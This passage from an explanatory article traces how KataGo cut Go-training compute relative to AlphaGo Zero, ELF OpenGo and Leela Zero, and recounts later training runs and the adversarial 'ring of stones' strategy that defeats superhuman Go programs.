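KataGo also uses its margin prediction in search, where it adds a small bonus for a larger margin to the chance of winning. This helps it choose between moves when it is so far ahead or behind that they all look equally won or lost, the situation that makes handicap games hard for ordinary programs. In the February tests, a version without the bonus learned more slowly, and its search results were less decisive, which made them worse training targets. According to Jane Street's post, KataGo had become one of the more popular programs online because it found strong moves even when starting far behind.

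### Inputs that describe the rules of the game

AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones, the recent moves and the color to play. Wu gave KataGo's some facts that a program can calculate from the rules, as programs before AlphaGo Zero had done. The inputs for each intersection include:

- whether its group has one, two or three liberties, the empty intersections next to a group that the opponent must fill to capture it;
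- whether the opponent can capture the stones there in a ladder, both now and in the two previous positions, and whether a move there would catch opposing stones in one;
- whether it is part of an area that one player is certain to keep, even if the opponent could play any number of moves in a row there.

The ladder inputs give KataGo the answer in positions that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo still had trouble with. In 1976, the computer scientist David Benson published the method for finding areas that are certain to belong to one player.

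Another input concerns komi. A 19 by 19 board has 361 points, an odd number, and the players usually own all of them at the end, so the margin before komi is almost always odd. A komi of 5.5 therefore nearly always gives the same winner as 6.5, while 7.5 changes the result of every game in which Black leads by 7 points before komi. In one example position, CGI's network estimated Black's chances at 42.4 percent for both 5.5 and 6.5 and at 34.0 percent for 7.5. Convolutional networks have difficulty working out whether a total is odd or even, so Wu supplied this as an input.

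KataGo also has a few rules that shorten the end of the game, such as not playing in settled areas once the opponent has passed several times in a row. Without these rules and the extra inputs, training took 1.55 times as much computation. Wu concluded that knowledge of the game still helps a lot but explains only a small part of KataGo's advantage. The extra inputs also make KataGo a less pure test of learning from nothing than AlphaZero, although they include no advice about how to play well.

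### The ablation runs compared

Each shorter run trained for about two days with the same settings as the main run, apart from the missing component. Wu then rated their networks by playing them against each other in about 147,000 games. This table compares their ratings after the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations of a 20x256 network.

| Removed component | Rating | Points lost | Slowdown | Where the idea came from |
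|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 1,329 | | | |
| Ownership and margin targets | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 | CGI and DarkForest |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 | Wu's earlier research and image recognition |
| Game-specific inputs and rules | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 | Go programs before AlphaGo Zero |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 | Wu |
| Opponent's reply | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 | DarkForest |
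| Forced playouts and pruning | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 | Wu |

The slowdown is how much more computation a run needed than the main run to reach the same rating. The run without ownership and margin targets reached 1,139 after 2.5 billion evaluations, and the main run reached that rating after about 1.5 billion.

The numbers are rough, and Wu expected them to differ considerably in a full-length run. He did only one run for each missing component, and Facebook's experience with large swings in strength suggests that two identical runs might have differed by more than 50 points. The order at the bottom of the table is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the top three and the rest is more likely to be real. Wu had also chosen the other settings, such as how many recent games to train on, to suit the complete program, so a program without playout cap randomization might do better with different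 ones. When he doubled the number of recent games for the run with a fixed cap of 600, it recovered part of its lost strength in the February tests.

### Smaller changes

KataGo uses a single network for every board size from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19. It places smaller boards inside the larger grid and resets everything outside the edge to zero after each layer, so that small boards have proper edges. Wu found that training on small boards helped slightly at first but later made the program somewhat weaker at 19 by 19 than one trained only on that size would be. He also varied komi, the number of handicap stones, and the rules about repeated positions.

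To keep the games varied, the February version started 5 percent of them with an unusual opening. It picked between 3 and 10 random moves, played the one the network rated highest, and adjusted komi to make the position fair. The volunteer project SAI had branched off from games in a similar way to study the effect of komi.

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo tested each new network before using it for self-play, but a candidate had to win only 100 of 200 games. This stopped networks that were clearly worse without holding up small improvements. Self-play, testing and training ran at the same time on different processors, so a slow test did not leave the other processors idle the way it had on Facebook's much larger cluster.

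### The matches against ELF OpenGo

Wu tested the June network in three matches of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final network. Both programs ran on a single V100, and ELF used its own search engine. The programs had equal playouts in one match and equal time in the other two.

| KataGo's conditions | ELF's conditions | KataGo's wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts a move, no batching | 1,600 playouts a move, no batching | 239 (60%) | 69 ± 36 |
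| 9 seconds a move | 16,000 playouts in batches of 16, about 9 seconds | 246 (62%) | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds a move | 16,000 playouts in batches of 32, about 7.5 seconds | 254 (64%) | 96 ± 37 |

The larger batches in the third match let ELF search the same number of playouts in less time, but somewhat lowered the playouts' quality. The ranges are two standard deviations. All three exclude zero, so KataGo was clearly stronger, but they overlap too much to tell whether the match conditions made a difference.

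A lead of 70 to 100 points is modest, smaller than the gain from doubling playouts. KataGo also finished ahead of ELF in a separate set of about 43,000 games between KataGo, ELF and Leela Zero. According to SAI's copy of the project page, KataGo's June network matched Leela Zero's network 200 or so at equal visits. That Leela Zero network had 40 blocks and KataGo's had 20, so KataGo would have had about twice as many playouts in equal time.

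Wu did not report any games against professionals. The evidence that KataGo was superhuman in June 2019 is its wins over ELF's final network, which was stronger than the prototype that had beaten Korean professionals 20–0. This assumes that strength against programs carries over to strength against people, which is reasonable for programs so far ahead of professionals, although they do have weaknesses in particular kinds of position.

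### The hardest problem in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*

Later in 2019 Wu tried KataGo on one such position, the 120th problem in the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves fights between huge groups with no room for error, and early choices can have effects a hundred moves later. People had spent years on it without settling the answer. According to Jane Street's post, strong programs, including the June version of KataGo, failed on it almost completely. The problem combines large fights and unusual shapes, which were known weaknesses of programs trained by self-play.

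Wu trained the June network for another week on the same 28 processors. About 70 percent of the games started from the problem, a sixth of these from the problem's first position and the rest from later positions in human solutions or in lines that KataGo preferred. The other 30 percent were ordinary games, to preserve its general strength. The aim was to find the best margin as well as the winner, so KataGo set komi in each game to the value it estimated to be fair.

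By the end KataGo played the problem well. It found most of the surprising moves people had discovered, and it suggested three new ones. It found one of the strangest known moves only in the last few days. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, helped with a preliminary analysis, and early human study seemed to support the new moves.

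Wu described the experiment as informal, and KataGo still misjudged some lines until it had searched tens of thousands of playouts. KataGo also had human help, since many of its games began in positions from human analysis, although Wu did not tell it which moves people thought best. The experiment still suggests that the June network failed at the problem because its ordinary games contained almost nothing like it. A 20x256 network could learn such positions once it had games to learn from, but a week on 28 processors is a lot of computation for one problem, and Wu left open whether another method would need less.

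## How much compute each effort used, and what the factor of 50 measures

Wu's factor of 50 compares KataGo's June 2019 training run with the one that produced Facebook's final ELF network. Both ran on Nvidia V100 processors, and both teams reported how many they used and for how long. Comparing KataGo with DeepMind's programs or Leela Zero is harder because the hardware differs and some of the totals are unknown.

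In this table, "est." marks outside estimates and calculations from published numbers. The other figures come from the projects themselves or from Wu's paper.

| Program | Self-play hardware | Length of run | Games | Playouts a move | Final network | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | Unpublished | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 20x256 | 8 to 52 TPU-years (est.) |
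| AlphaGo Zero, long run | Unpublished | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 40x256 | About 2 × 10^23 operations (est.) |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours (preprint) or 13 days (*Science*) | 21 million (preprint) | 800 | 20x256 | 19 or 178 TPU-years (est.) |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s | 16 days, of which 13 to 14 led to the final network | About 20 million | 1,600 | 20x256 | 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | November 2017 to February 2021 | Total unknown | 1,600 or 3,200 (sources differ) | 40x256 | About 10 times KataGo's (est.) |
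| KataGo, June 2019 | 16 V100s, later 24 | 19 days | 4.2 million | 225 on average, later 400 | 20x256 | 1.4 GPU-years |
| Fine Art | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Processors multiplied by time

The main calculation multiplies the number of processors by the length of the run:

$$\text{ELF: } \frac{2{,}000 \times 13.5 \text{ days}}{365} \approx 74 \text{ GPU-years} \qquad \text{KataGo: } \frac{27 \times 19 \text{ days}}{365} \approx 1.4 \text{ GPU-years}$$

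The ratio of ELF's GPU-years to KataGo's is about 53. Wu counted only 13 to 14 days for ELF because Facebook's team took its final network from a point before the end of the run. With the full 16 days, ELF's total would be 88 GPU-years and the ratio 62. KataGo's 27 processors also include the ones that tested and trained networks, while ELF's 2,000 only played games. KataGo's self-play alone took about 1.2 GPU-years. The factor of 50 is therefore slightly low as a ratio of hardware time.

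The two runs took a similar number of days, but ELF's used about 75 times as many GPUs. On KataGo's 27 GPUs, ELF's 74 GPU-years would have taken 2.7 years. Dividing KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years across 2,000 GPUs gives six hours, but nobody could train the program that quickly. A network has to learn from one set of games before it can play better ones, and a single ELF self-play game took about an hour.

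Training faster therefore takes more computation in total. Facebook's cluster had 64,000 games in progress at any time, so much of the data came from networks that were already out of date. Nobody has measured how much extra computation this required, but part of the factor of 50 comes from using 2,000 processors at once.

### Counting network evaluations

Hardware time also depends on how well a group uses its processors. A badly written program can leave them idle, which says nothing about the learning method. Wu therefore made a second comparison, which counts the network evaluations in self-play and weights each one by the size of the network:

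$$\text{cost of one evaluation} \propto b \times c^2$$

Here b is the number of blocks and c the number of channels. The unit is one evaluation of a 20x256 network. Applied to KataGo's four network sizes, the weights look like this:

| Network | Cost per evaluation | Games played at this size | Cost in 20x256 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x96 | 0.04 | 0.4 million | 0.02 million |
| 10x128 | 0.13 | 0.6 million | 0.08 million |
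| 15x192 | 0.42 | 1.5 million | 0.63 million |
| 20x256 | 1 | 1.7 million | 1.70 million |
| Total | | 4.2 million | 2.4 million |

For KataGo, Wu simply counted the evaluations. For ELF, he multiplied the average length of its published games by 1,600 playouts a move and took off 20 percent, because a search sometimes reaches a position it has already evaluated and can reuse the result. ELF had played about 17 million games by the time of its final network. At roughly 140 moves each, that makes

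$$17{,}000{,}000 \times 140 \times 1{,}600 \times 0.8 \approx 3 \text{ trillion evaluations}$$

Wu again found a factor of about 50, which would put KataGo's total at around 60 billion weighted evaluations. The two methods agree because both programs ran at similar speeds on a V100. Each V100 made about 1,300 weighted evaluations a second for ELF, after the 20 percent discount, and about 900 for KataGo in the first two days of its run, so the saving doesn't come from faster code.

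*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, describes these as the two usual ways to estimate compute. Multiplying hardware by time is less certain because it requires assumptions about how the training went.

Counting evaluations removes differences in chips, batching and idle time, but it leaves out the compute used for training, for test matches, and for calculating KataGo's extra inputs, such as whether a ladder succeeds. It also treats a network's running time as exactly proportional to its size, which is only roughly true. Wu counted every KataGo game as if it were played on a full board, although at least half were on smaller boards, and this overstates KataGo's compute. Above all, we can't tell from the count how much of the difference comes from better learning techniques and how much from other choices,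 such as the number of playouts per move.

### How much of the factor the techniques explain

Wu's ablation runs measure how much training slows when each of six components is removed. If the components' effects are independent, the slowdowns multiply. Playout cap randomization, forced playouts with pruning, global pooling and predicting the opponent's reply would work in other games too. The other two, the ownership and margin targets and the game-specific inputs, apply only to Go.

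$$\underbrace{1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30}_{\text{general: } 3.6} \times \underbrace{1.65 \times 1.55}_{\text{specific to Go: } 2.6} \approx 9.1$$

Dividing 50 by 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5 that the ablation runs don't explain. The six components account for a little over half of the reduction in compute on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

The product may be too low or too high, because Wu removed one component at a time and did not report a run without all six. If two components do partly the same job, removing either one has little effect, and the product understates what they achieve together. This may be true of the ownership targets and the prediction of the opponent's reply, since both give the network more to learn from each position. If one component works only in the presence of another, the product counts the same benefit twice.

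Wu suspected that 9.1 was too low, because the ablation runs lasted only about two days and several techniques were still becoming more useful when he stopped. Each of the six slowdown factors would need to be only about a third larger in a full-length run for their product to reach about 50.

Other differences between the two projects must also have contributed:

- **Growing the network.** Facebook used a 20x256 network from the start, while KataGo used smaller ones for its first 2.5 million games. By the table of network sizes, this cut KataGo's cost by a factor of about 1.7, or slightly less, since the early games also had fewer playouts. The ablation runs could not detect this because they all grew their networks too.
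- **Playouts per move.** Facebook spent 1,600 playouts on every move, twice as many as AlphaZero and four to seven times KataGo's average. The factor of 1.37 for randomization does not include whatever Facebook lost by going far above the fixed caps that Wu tried.
- **Length of training.** Facebook's team thought that half as many training batches might have given similar strength, which would have roughly halved the cost.

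These could account for the whole remainder without any contribution from longer ablation runs, but nobody has tested them together. Wu said he lacked the resources to rebuild a system of thousands of processors for an exact comparison.

Careful tuning is a less likely explanation. Wu had enough computing power for only a few test runs, and he set the weights of the new terms in the loss function mostly by guessing, checking only that each had a moderate influence on training compared with the main terms. Someone with more computing power could probably have made KataGo more efficient still.

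### DeepMind's runs as the baseline

The factor of 50 is KataGo's reduction in compute relative to ELF OpenGo, which reimplemented DeepMind's method. The published figures suggest that the reduction relative to DeepMind's own short runs was smaller.

AlphaZero's total compute depends on the paper used. The 34 hours of training reported in the preprint by Silver and colleagues give 19 TPU-years, and the 13 days reported in the *Science* article give 178. Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years corresponds to about three days of training, which matches neither paper.

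The two runs ended about equally strong, but the preprint's run took 165,000 steps and 8 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and the later run took 74,000 steps and 30 hours. The later run probably generated many more games for each training step. DeepMind's own two runs of one algorithm differed in self-play hardware time by a factor of nearly four up to that point and about nine over the full runs.

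TPUs and graphics processors are not equal units either. In a note to the *Science* article, Silver and colleagues say a first-generation TPU is roughly as fast as a Titan V, a card from the same generation as the V100. KataGo would then have used about 14 times less compute than AlphaZero by the preprint's figures, and about 130 times less by the article's. But comparing the self-play speed that Tian and colleagues reported with AlphaGo Zero's suggests that a TPU did the work of two or three V100s. Tian and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s, but it measured training, which first-generation TPUs could not do.

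The count of evaluations avoids this problem. If DeepMind's games were about as long as Facebook's, and the same 20 percent discount applies, the totals come out as follows:

| Run | Weighted evaluations (est.) | Against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 0.9 trillion | 15 times |
| AlphaZero, 34 hours | 1.9 trillion | 30 times |
| ELF OpenGo, to its final network | 3.0 trillion | 50 times |
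| KataGo, June 2019 | 0.06 trillion | 1 |

By this estimate, Facebook used about three times as many evaluations as DeepMind's three-day run. Nobody outside DeepMind can play against AlphaGo Zero to find out which network is stronger, so this doesn't show that Facebook's run was less efficient. Tian and colleagues called their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang puts KataGo's reduction in compute at a factor of 40 and adds that he isn't certain KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

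The largest omission in DeepMind's papers is the hardware used for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which outsiders have tried to estimate from the speed of play. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, calculated that 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move add up to about 8 years of thinking time, so about 1,000 games must have been running at once for three days. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates about 1,600 machines with four TPUs each, or 52 TPU-years.

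AlphaZero's numbers support the low end. Its 5,000 TPUs ran for a total of 612 million seconds and played 21 million games, or 29 TPU-seconds per game. At the reported 0.2 seconds a move, one TPU per game could play 146 moves, close to the 140 moves of Facebook's games. Four TPUs per game would have had time for only 36 moves. AlphaGo Zero took 0.4 seconds a move for twice as many playouts, which is the same speed, so it probably also used one TPU per game.

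The 40-day run was far larger. alexlyzhov (2021), in *AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, treats AlphaGo Zero's compute as about equal to the 2 × 10^23 operations he calculated for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*. The size of the network gives nearly the same answer:

1. A 40x256 network has about 47 million weights and applies almost all of them at each of the 361 intersections, with one multiplication and one addition each time. One evaluation takes about 3.4 × 10^10 operations.
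2. At 140 moves a game and with the 20 percent discount, 29 million games need about 5.2 trillion evaluations.
3. The product is about 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

By the same method, ELF's run took about 5 × 10^22 operations and KataGo's about 10^21, less than a hundredth of the computation of DeepMind's long run. This ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because the long run produced a much stronger network than the three-day one, and nobody knows how KataGo's June network would have done against the long run's network. The counts also cover different kinds of operations, since first-generation TPUs calculate with 8-bit integers and Facebook used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, states that the database reports integer operations for older models where those were the relevant ones.

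The long run also influenced how much compute people thought AI needed. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used it as the endpoint of a 300,000-fold rise in training compute since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. A trend through the largest runs shows how much compute the leading laboratories chose to use, and KataGo reached superhuman strength with far less only two years after AlphaGo Zero.

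### The factor of 10 against Leela Zero

Nobody knows what hardware Leela Zero's volunteers used, so its compute can be compared with KataGo's only by counting neural network evaluations. Wu estimated that count the same way he had for ELF, and filled gaps where Leela Zero's old training data was no longer online. By this measure, KataGo needed about a tenth as much computation to reach comparable strength.

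If KataGo's total was 60 billion evaluations, Leela Zero's would be about 600 billion. Pascutto's GTX 1080 Ti could evaluate a 20x256 network roughly 340 times a second, so it would have needed 55 years to do 600 billion evaluations. Doing them in the first 14 months or so of the project would have taken about 50 such cards running around the clock, which is consistent with Pascutto's remarks about the volunteers' combined power.

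Wu called the factor of 10 conservative, and most known distortions do make Leela Zero look more efficient. Its later networks had 40 blocks, and Wu rated all networks at an equal number of playouts, which favors larger ones. He also left out the compute used to generate the games that Leela Zero took from Facebook's prototype networks. The project ran for years on a modest number of machines, so it wasted less compute on outdated games than a two-week run on a large cluster. Early bugs in Leela Zero's run make it look less efficient, but they mainly affect the comparison at amateur strength.

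The same advantages help explain why Leela Zero seems about five times as efficient as ELF, even though both followed DeepMind's method closely. Leela Zero was a volunteer project that started with tiny networks and trained slowly, and it got more strength from each evaluation than ELF, for which a company trained a full-size network in two weeks.

### Trial runs

All of these totals cover a single successful run. None includes the failed attempts and tests that led up to it.

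The published details allow a rough estimate of KataGo's total compute. The February run used between 19 and 35 processors for a week, or about 0.5 GPU-years. The final paper's ten ablation runs took two days each on up to 20 processors, which adds about 1 GPU-year. Together, these runs used about as much compute as the June run. These figures leave out everything Wu tried before February, so KataGo's total was at least 3 GPU-years.

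Facebook's tests used more compute because each one was larger. It chose the exploration constant with three shortened runs of up to 500,000 batches each, a third of the main run. If these used the full network and as many games per batch as the main run, together they took about as much compute as it did. Facebook also extended the main run to 2 million batches and trained the prototype that beat the Korean professionals, but it never reported the prototype's compute. Including the known trial runs for both projects leaves the ratio of their compute at roughly 50.

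For DeepMind, there are only estimates in dollars. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about 10 million dollars, including experiments before the final run. It relies partly on Hassabis's remark that the hardware used to develop the program had cost up to 35 million dollars, although other DeepMind projects also used that hardware. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* gives about 3 million dollars for the three-day run and, by coincidence, 35 million for repeating all the experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper. This 35 million is for computing time, not for buying machines.

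KataGo also benefited from other people's trial runs. Wu adopted Leela Zero's method of starting untried moves slightly below the position's average value, and SAI's small adjustment to the move probabilities. His choice of long searches for policy training drew on the Leela Zero contributor's experiments with playout numbers. Those tests ran on other people's computers, and no group's total includes them.

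## KataGo's public run since 2020, and a weakness the programs share

Wu trained KataGo again for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, the new run surpassed the June 2019 network in 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. That is about 1 GPU-year, compared with 1.4 for the earlier run. Wu later used up to 46 GPUs.

The ratings in this table come from tens of thousands of games among KataGo's own networks at 1,200 playouts a move. The GPU-years are calculated from the number of processors in use.

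| Point in training | GPU-years so far | Strongest network | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 run, final network | 1.4 | 20x256 | 908 |
| 2020 run, day 15 | 1.2 | 20x256 | 959 |
| Day 38 | 3.5 | 20x256 | 1,293 |
| Day 64 | 6.8 | 30x320 | 1,524 |
| Day 117 | 13.4 | 40x256 | 1,687 |
| Day 157 | 18.4 | 40x256 | 1,919 |

Doubling the compute between days 64 and 117 added only 163 points. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, wrote in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that ratings in many games grow roughly with the logarithm of the compute, so each doubling adds a similar amount. The rating rose faster than that in the last 40 days because Wu cut the learning rate twice, which raised the 40-block network by about 230 points in less than two weeks.

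Comparing networks at equal playouts again makes the larger ones look stronger than they are. The best 20x256 network of the 2020 run was rated 1,645, which is 737 points higher than the June 2019 network of the same size.

Small networks also improved a lot when Wu kept training them on games played by larger ones. The 10x128 network was rated −280 when it stopped self-play and later reached 300. A 15x192 network given the same extra training came close to the strength of ELF OpenGo's 20-block network.

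### The volunteers' run

KataGo opened its training to volunteers on 28 November 2020, continuing from where its 2020 run ended. Volunteers' machines play the games, as they did for Leela Zero, but each contributor must register an account. By autumn 2026, KataGo's training site listed 958 networks and 106 million training games from 1,520 people, more than three times as many games as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced.

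In April 2024 the same site showed 59.7 million games from 1,092 people, so the volunteers have produced about 50,000 games a day both before and since. The 15 largest contributors generated 63 percent of the games, and in one recent week a single account generated 38 percent of that week's games.

The methods kept changing during the run:

- **January 2022.** Self-play moved from a 40-block to a 60-block network.
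- **March 2022.** KataGo's *Releases* describes a search that runs on a graph instead of a tree. The same position often arises from the same moves in a different order. A tree stores and evaluates each copy separately, while a graph keeps one copy and shares the result.
- **Early 2023.** A network of 18 blocks with a new design was about as strong as the 60-block networks and ran faster.
- **May 2024.** A 28-block version ran about as slowly as the old 60-block networks but was much stronger.
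- **March and April 2026.** An outside contributor, with support from the company ZhiziGo, released networks trained mostly on KataGo's public games. One used a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A larger one took over self-play.
- **August 2026.** The run switched to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can relate any intersection to any other in a single layer. In September the developers reported that problems in training were probably still holding the new networks back.

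The site's rating graph is a poor measure of the total gain, because its ratings come from games between KataGo networks at equal playouts and, according to the site, may be mildly inflated. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, gives a better indication. It estimates that the strongest network of 2022, using 512 playouts a move, was about 100 rating points stronger than the June 2019 network would be with 80,000. It also estimates that the 2022 network took at least 43 GPU-years to train, still less than the 74 that Facebook used for ELF OpenGo.

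### Against AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Shin Jinseo

KataGo never played AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so they can only be compared through other opponents. Wang and colleagues used a similar indirect method to compare KataGo with people. They started from Facebook's prototype, which beat Korean professionals 20–0, and assumed it would win at least 90 percent of games against the best human. They then added the measured gaps in strength between the prototype, Facebook's final network, and KataGo's networks of 2019 and 2022. This put the 2022 network with 512 playouts at about 4,500 on goratings.org, a site that rates professionals, where the top human had 3,845.

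Wang and colleagues also estimated the rating of AlphaZero with 800 playouts, using results against two much weaker programs, GnuGo and Pachi. The estimates ranged from 3,174 to 3,813, depending on which program and settings they used for the comparison. A third estimate, based on Lee Sedol, put AlphaZero slightly above him. All of these are below KataGo's rating, but they vary by more than 600 points, too much to measure the gap. They expected KataGo and AlphaGo Zero not to be "wildly dissimilar", with recent KataGo versions probably stronger. That is a reasonable guess, given how much longer KataGo has trained, but nobody can test it without DeepMind's networks.

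In 2026 KataGo played a handicap match against Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked professional, giving him two stones and a large time advantage. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers chose these terms to make the match roughly equal. Shin won 2–1, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, a summary on an anonymous site. In the last game he had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

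Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. A program that won 70 percent of such games would still lose a three-game match about 22 percent of the time. But the result is a reason for caution about the rating estimates. A lead of 600 points means winning 97 percent of even games. If two stones and extra time can make a top professional roughly equal to the program, either free moves are worth more at this level than the 175 to 200 points each that DeepMind's early matches implied, or the estimated lead is too large.

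### What it costs to train a strong program now

How much computing a new project needs today depends largely on how much it reuses from earlier ones. According to its developer, KataGo's public code can train a network from random play to strong amateur level in days on ordinary consumer hardware. Anyone who only wants a superhuman program can download one for free.

The best-documented recent run from scratch came from researchers studying KataGo's weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on its own self-play games, using a recipe similar to KataGo's. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days. The network won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 playouts a move. KataGo's June 2019 network was stronger and took slightly less compute to train, so switching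 to a transformer did not reduce the compute needed.

A newer method called Gumbel search reduces the computation needed for self-play. The developer p3achyjr, who individually reproduced AlphaZero as p3achygo, credits it with letting people build such programs without huge amounts of hardware. p3achyjr explains that it works well even with very few playouts, where AlphaZero's ordinary search teaches the network little. Gumbel search picks a handful of candidate moves, partly at random and weighted by the policy, splits the playouts among them, and repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates.

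AI agents can now do much of the programming and experimentation too. Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that coding models had made it much easier to build what once took a team of researchers at DeepMind. His *AutoGo* describes a 2026 project in which Anthropic's model Claude ran the experiments. Jang asked for an experiment, Claude launched the jobs on GPU machines and interpreted the results, and Jang gave feedback. Claude also had a standing procedure for improving a chosen metric, such as the network's error or self-play speed, without further instructions.

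The project page lists four machines with workstation graphics cards, and the company Prime Intellect donated the computing credits. Jang does not give the total GPU time or a cost. His best network won 77 percent of its games against the KataGo network that ran self-play from April 2026, a lead of about 210 Elo points. The page doesn't give the number of games or the playouts per side, and a difference in playouts alone could produce that margin.

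Jang found it useful to have Claude run the training loop one step at a time and stop when a step became unstable. He also recommends alternating between playing games and training at first, because faults are much harder to find when both run at once. He lost a lot of time on software for distributing the jobs. The project shows that an agent can do a large share of the work when a person directs it and the method is well known. It does not show what Claude would need without KataGo's published methods, and a single case can't establish a typical cost.

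### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program that on average plays far better than people could still have exploitable flaws. They trained an adversary, a program whose only aim is to beat one particular opponent.

The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position but didn't need to see its weights. The adversary's own network was only 6x96 and started from random weights. It first played early, weak KataGo networks. As it began to win, it moved on to stronger networks, and then to opponents using more playouts.

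The first successful adversary exploited the end of the game. KataGo played without search, using only the network's first choice, and passed when its value output gave it more than a 99.5 percent chance of winning. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The scoring rules counted every stone still on the board, so the area where the adversary had left scattered stones didn't count as KataGo's, and the adversary won. In a typical game, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points one move before KataGo lost by 86. This adversary took 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9 percent of its games.

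KataGo no longer lost to the attack when it used 32 playouts a move, and a rule against passing too early stopped the attack entirely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule added, and it found a different strategy that also worked when KataGo used search. The next table gives this adversary's results against the 2022 network without the rule. The adversary used 600 playouts a move throughout.

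| KataGo's playouts a move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that this network is superhuman above 128 playouts a move. Ten million playouts take more than an hour a move even on expensive consumer hardware, and are more than a hundred times the number Facebook's prototype used against the Korean professionals.

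Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which was about 14 percent of what the 2022 KataGo network needed but four times what the whole June 2019 run used. An earlier version with about half as much training won 94 percent of games at 4,096 playouts.

The adversary is a weak Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

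### The ring of stones

The second strategy relies on capturing one large group. A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both. The opponent can capture a surrounded group that lacks them. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo does so, and its surrounding stones join into a closed ring.
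2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside, often loosely and with obvious gaps.
3. KataGo could usually save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the stones around it, but plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the remaining liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The danger is obvious to a human well before then, and a novice can learn to avoid it.

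Wu suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. For example, if the network counted a group's liberties by passing a total from stone to stone, the total could travel around a ring and include the same liberties twice, making the group look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of a specific fault in the network. They compared its internal values on a ring position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The values were similar through the early layers, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. The same channels changed when Wu later trained KataGo on ring positions.

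More search helps, but slowly. For each of ten lost games, an expert on the team picked the last position where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 playouts, but with 500,000 it ranked a winning move first in eight. The fully trained adversary, however, set deeper traps. When KataGo used 10 million playouts, its decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. In five positions from games it had played with a million playouts, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

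### People and the other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the pattern by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 playouts a move.

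Other players have since used the same pattern against ELF OpenGo, Fine Art, Leela Zero and SAI, and Tseng and colleagues add Golaxy to the list. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, with both programs at superhuman settings, although a program at beginner's level should not win any. It may have done much worse than a person who could adapt because it was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

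DeepMind's method has a similar weakness, though perhaps not the same flaw. Wang and colleagues cite a parallel study by Timbers and others, who trained an opponent against a replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 65 percent of games when the replica used 800 playouts a move.

### Defences

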